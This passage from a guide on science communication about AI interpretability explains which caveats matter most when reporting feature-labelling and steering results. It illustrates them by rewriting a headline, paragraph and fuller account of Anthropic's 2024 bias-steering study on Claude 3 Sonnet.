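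These results suggest that writers on interpretability do better to give counts than general warnings. "The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials" is more informative than "the swap doesn't always work", and will probably reduce readers' trust less.

### Whether these results apply to AI

These experiments are good evidence that a qualification doesn't have to drive readers away. They are weaker evidence that it will correct a misunderstanding about a feature, because Bott and colleagues measured how confident the researchers seemed, not what readers thought the study had found. In another of their experiments, the caveats were nonsense. One warned that testosterone also increased activity in a brain area, which has no bearing on the conclusion about empathy. Simply introducing the sentence as a caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by about six points.

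In health news, a caveat usually makes readers less sure of a claim they have understood, such as that vitamin D prevents cancer. But someone who reads about a "deception" feature may believe a claim the researchers never made, such as that the model planned to lie. If the caveat is only that more research is needed, that reader may conclude that the model *probably* planned to lie, so the caveat has to replace the false claim with the correct one.

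Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this problem with explanations of a different kind of AI system, which scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The nine people they interviewed read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer, but often made one up without noticing when it was missing. For example, one chart showed how changing a single piece of information about the applicant would affect the score, and participants treated the shape of the curve as evidence of that information's importance.

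More explanations, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people what the chart couldn't show and why, and gave them an explanation that answered the question. In a test with 316 people, this made them significantly better at recognising conclusions the chart didn't support. Because the chatbot also gave people new information, the test doesn't show that stating the limits would be enough by itself. But it suggests a useful form for a caveat about a feature: "This shows which texts the feature responds to. Researchers would have to change the feature to find out whether it affects the answer."

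*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied 208 people who were checking facts with an AI system's help. Some saw an explanation of the system's verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some only a number for the uncertainty. All of them could open the documents the system had used, and they overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information. Readers of an article about a feature might also benefit from seeing a few of the texts that activate it.

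There is very little evidence on interpretability itself. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where non-experts can copy an activation from one text into another and watch the answer change. A study with 61 people compared it with an existing teaching tool, but was inconclusive about how much participants learned. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes another such tool, but its user study collected only subjective ratings. None of these experiments compared the same report about a feature with and without a caveat, so the ranking below relies partly on judgement.

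### Ranking the qualifications

A qualification is important if, without it, many readers would believe something false that could affect a decision. The table ranks common qualifications from most to least important and suggests the shortest form of text that should still include each.

| Qualification | False belief it prevents | Keep it in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested intention or experience | The model meant to do it, or felt something | One sentence, through the choice of verb |
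| Which model, and on what test | AI systems in general behave this way | One sentence |
| Researchers changed the model | The model does this by itself | One sentence |
| What else changed, and how strong the steering was | Researchers can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone | A paragraph, or one sentence if the side effect is as large as the main effect |
| How many examples or features the researchers tried | What the reader sees is typical | A paragraph |
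| How often the label fits | The feature is active only when the thing in its label is present | A paragraph, or one sentence if someone proposes to use the feature as an alarm |
| Whether an instruction does as well | Only this method could have produced the result | A paragraph |
| Who or what wrote the label | Researchers confirmed the meaning, or found the name inside the model | A paragraph, where a clause is enough |
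| Layer, type of autoencoder, exact settings | Few false beliefs, but specialists need these to check the result | A note |

Intention and experience come first because they affect whether people blame a model, trust it or worry about its welfare. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that how a model is described can affect these judgements. The experiments with humanlike articles mostly found no change in broader opinions about AI, so the effect may depend on the presentation and the question.

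It is better to avoid implying a motive than to imply one and add a disclaimer. "This doesn't mean that the model is conscious" adds a sentence and can still leave a claim about lying uncorrected, as with the experiment on Llama. "Claude lied about the total" needs evidence that most studies don't have, but it can be replaced with "Claude gave the wrong total", which needs no disclaimer.

Naming the model adds only a word or two, and "Claude 3 Sonnet" lets readers find out that the result concerns a model from 2024. Specialists also need the layer number to identify the feature, but general readers can do without it because "layer 18" is unlikely to correct any belief they hold.

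Where the other qualifications belong depends on how well the evidence supports the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the support as weak if the label comes only from selected texts that activate the feature. It is moderate if the label also predicts the feature's activity on new texts, and stronger if the label holds up when tested on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The origin of a weakly supported label belongs in the sentence itself, as in "a feature that an automatic system labelled 'deception'". After the stronger tests, it can go into a note, which shortens the main text.

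General caveats such as "more research is needed" aren't in the table because they apply to nearly every study and correct no particular belief. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* similarly criticizes stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can leave readers too certain because they give no information about the science. Bott and colleagues found that specific caveats conveyed more caution than general ones, which supports leaving the general ones out.

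### One result at three lengths

In its 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic increased the steering strength of a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" in Claude 3 Sonnet from 0 to 5. The overall bias score on BBQ, a multiple-choice test that measures nine kinds of social bias, fell by about 3%. The age bias score fell by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%.

Before shortening this result, a writer has to work out how reliable it is. Anthropic doesn't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If a bias score started at 30%, a relative fall of 17% would lower it to about 25%, while a fall of 17 percentage points would lower it to 13%.

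The size of the overall change is also uncertain. With only ten answers per question, the results in Anthropic's charts fluctuated, especially around a steering strength of 0, the starting point for this comparison. The caption to the overall bias chart in Durmus et al. (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, identifies two other features as having significant effects and doesn't mention this one.

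Selection may also have made the result look better. Anthropic singled out this feature and a "neutrality" feature as promising only after testing all 29 features on nine kinds of bias. Some of those 261 combinations would look good by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why turning this feature up tended to lower all nine kinds of bias, although errors in the starting point could affect several of the comparisons at once.

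#### The headline

A misleading headline might read:

> Scientists find AI's fairness switch and cut its prejudice by 17%

"AI" should say "one model". "Fairness switch" presents an automatically generated label as a function, and suggests a part that is either on or off. "Prejudice" describes an attitude, but the result was a test score. The 17% figure is accurate, but it applies to age bias, one of the kinds that fell most, and readers will take it as the overall result.

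An accurate headline is only slightly longer:

> Internal adjustment cut Claude 3 Sonnet's bias score by about 3% on one test

"Internal adjustment" makes clear, without a technical term, that somebody changed the model. The headline leaves out the feature's label because "multiple perspectives" would suggest that Claude became more open-minded, which nobody tested. It also leaves out the figures for age and disability because either would distract from the overall result. Most readers will take the 3% as a relative change, the smaller of its two possible meanings, so the headline may understate the reported fall but won't exaggerate it.

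An editor may object that 3% isn't exciting. That may be a reason to choose another story, but it doesn't justify using the 17%.

#### The paragraph

> In their model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature (a pattern in the model's internal activity) that an automatic system had labelled "multiple perspectives and balance". This lowered the model's overall score on a multiple-choice test of social bias by about 3%, and scores for some kinds of bias fell more, including age (17%). The measurements were noisy, so chance may explain part of the change. The researchers had tried 29 features, and this was one of the two most promising. They didn't check whether telling the model to consider several perspectives would have reduced bias as much.

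We can restore the 17% here because the overall figure comes before it. Adding the 7% for disability wouldn't help the reader understand more. The paragraph mentions noise because the overall change is small. If the score had fallen by half, the number of answers per question could have gone into a note.

The last sentence deals with the obvious alternative, giving the model written instructions. Durmus et al. compared steering with instructions only on questions about abortion and immigration, where instructions had large effects. The share of anti-abortion answers was 12.8% when the researchers told the model to support abortion rights in general, and 83% when they told it to oppose abortion in general. Their results don't show whether an instruction would have lowered the bias score.

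This paragraph can leave out side effects, even though they are fairly high in the table, because the feature didn't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on the bias test at the strengths Anthropic considered usable. The "neutrality" feature did reduce it slightly, so a paragraph about that feature should include that.

#### The fuller account

In October 2024, Anthropic tested whether it could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by turning features up and down. Features are patterns that a second network had found in the model's internal activity. An automatic system had labelled each feature from texts on which it was active, so the labels didn't show how the features would affect the model's answers. The researchers picked 29 features out of millions, mostly ones with labels related to bias, identity or politics, and gave the model a multiple-choice test covering nine kinds of bias.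 Turning up the feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with little effect on accuracy in the test. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are percentage points, and it based them on only ten answers per question. Pushing features much harder damaged the model's general knowledge, and some features had unexpected effects. For example, turning up one labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the scores for both gender bias and age bias. Anthropic called its results mixed. It didn't test whether the model became less biased in ordinary conversation, or whether a written instruction would have lowered the bias score as much.

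With this much space, the writer can explain where labels come from instead of just calling them automatic. The account includes the gender feature because readers might otherwise conclude that labels reliably predict effects. It still omits the other 27 features, the political questions and most of the technical details.

A note for specialists could say that Durmus et al. list the feature as number 18821214, "Multiple perspectives, balanced views", and that the steering strength was 5 in a usable range of −5 to 5. The number helps distinguish it from another feature on the same list, "Balanced presentation of viewpoints". The note could also cite later work on the same problem, such as *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), which computes a steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias from 300 examples.

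When cutting a hedge, a writer should check that the sentence still refers to what the researchers measured. Anthropic wrote that its neutrality feature reduced bias "without necessarily impacting capabilities we tested too much". *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary of the study on a course website, says the feature did this "without negatively affecting text quality". The summary drops "necessarily" and "too much", but the change from "capabilities we tested" to "text quality" is more serious, because Anthropic's measurements came from multiple-choice tests, which don't measure writing quality.

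### Pictures

Pictures of features usually show only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a caption should state how the researchers chose the examples and what share of all tokens activate the feature. If there is room for four texts, two could be ones that activate it more weakly.

Colour grids such as heatmaps are a risky choice for general readers. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, and ten of them said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps. Several asked for a more direct display of the words. A few sentences with the active words highlighted would probably be easier to follow.

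The limits of a picture should be stated next to it. Lincroft and colleagues made this a design rule, reasoning that people won't read a caveat together with a result if the two appear in different places. Their study didn't test that rule separately, but pictures often circulate without the article, and a caveat inside the image stays with it.

A clear caption doesn't guarantee that readers understand the picture. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their own understanding of pictures of an AI system's decisions higher, and trusted the system more, when a language model had added a written explanation. A better check than asking readers whether they understand is to show the draft to someone outside the field and ask what the researchers did and found, and what the picture doesn't show.

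Charts of steering results should include the unsteered model for comparison, along with the full range of steering strengths the researchers tested. A chart that stops at the best setting leaves out the point where answers start to get worse.

### Interactive demonstrations

A demonstration lets people test a claim on examples that the researchers didn't choose. In the PatchLens study, 21 of the 32 people who used the website wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used the other tool. A demonstration that offers only prepared prompts is closer to a set of selected examples, and the page should say so.

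Open-ended use can confuse beginners when a change has no effect. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something from such a result, but a beginner can't tell whether it is real, the prompt is unsuitable or the tool is broken. A demonstration can prepare visitors by including one prompt on which steering fails and explaining why the failure is informative.

The most useful addition to a steering demonstration is an unsteered copy of the model that answers the same question beside the steered one. Visitors could also switch to an equally large push in a random direction, or to a written instruction instead of steering. These options would let them make the comparisons that researchers use to judge steering. If the slider goes past the point where the model stops working properly, its scale should mark that point.

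Even a striking change on one prompt supports only a narrow claim. PatchLens replaces an activation at one layer and one token, for one pair of texts. The result can show that the information there affected the answer in that case, but not that the model stores the information only there or that the same place matters for other texts.

### Quotations

A quotation such as "We can now see what the model is thinking" needs the same checks as the writer's own sentences. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* found that the press officers it interviewed saw quotations as a place for elaboration and for things that aren't facts, but readers may not make that distinction. It cites advice from Fiona Fox, director of the UK's Science Media Centre, that quotation marks "should not be used to dress up overstatement". If the researcher won't change an exaggerated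 quotation, the writer can paraphrase the accurate part or add the missing limit straight after the quotation.

Quotations from a model need more care. If the model was steered, the writer should mention that when introducing the quotation, and should also state how many answers the researchers collected and how they chose this one. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is better evidence of how the steered model behaves if it was a typical answer than if it was the funniest of 500.

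The reasoning that a model writes before its answer isn't a transcript of its computation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) found that how the steps depended on one another differed substantially from what readers assumed. It is accurate to say "the model wrote that it was being tested", but saying "the model realised it was being tested" needs further evidence.

### When a headline overshoots

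Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so it helps to submit an accurate one with the article and a note explaining which words must not change. For the Claude 3 Sonnet story, the note might say, "Please keep 'on one test', because nobody has measured whether the model is less biased in conversation." Researchers can do the same for journalists. The strong link between press releases and news suggests that a developer should check its own announcement before blaming reporters.

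Publicizing exaggeration in press releases may reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases in its 2014 sample overstated causal claims, compared with 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues' study of health news had been widely publicized. The paper notes that other factors or ordinary fluctuation could explain the fall. Exaggeration in news stories didn't fall significantly.

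If a bad headline has already appeared, the writer should send the editor a specific replacement of about the same length, which the editor can use immediately. The first sentence of the article may need changing too. A caveat near the end won't correct the headline, since many readers will never reach it.

People who see a correction may keep using the original claim. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still referred to the cylinders when asked about the cause. A correction that only withdraws a claim leaves readers without an explanation of what happened. A better approach is that of Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, which explained why a conclusion didn't follow and then supplied the missing information.

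A correction to the misleading headline above could read: "An earlier headline said that scientists had cut AI's prejudice by 17%. That figure was for age bias in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on a multiple-choice test. The model's overall bias score fell by about 3%."
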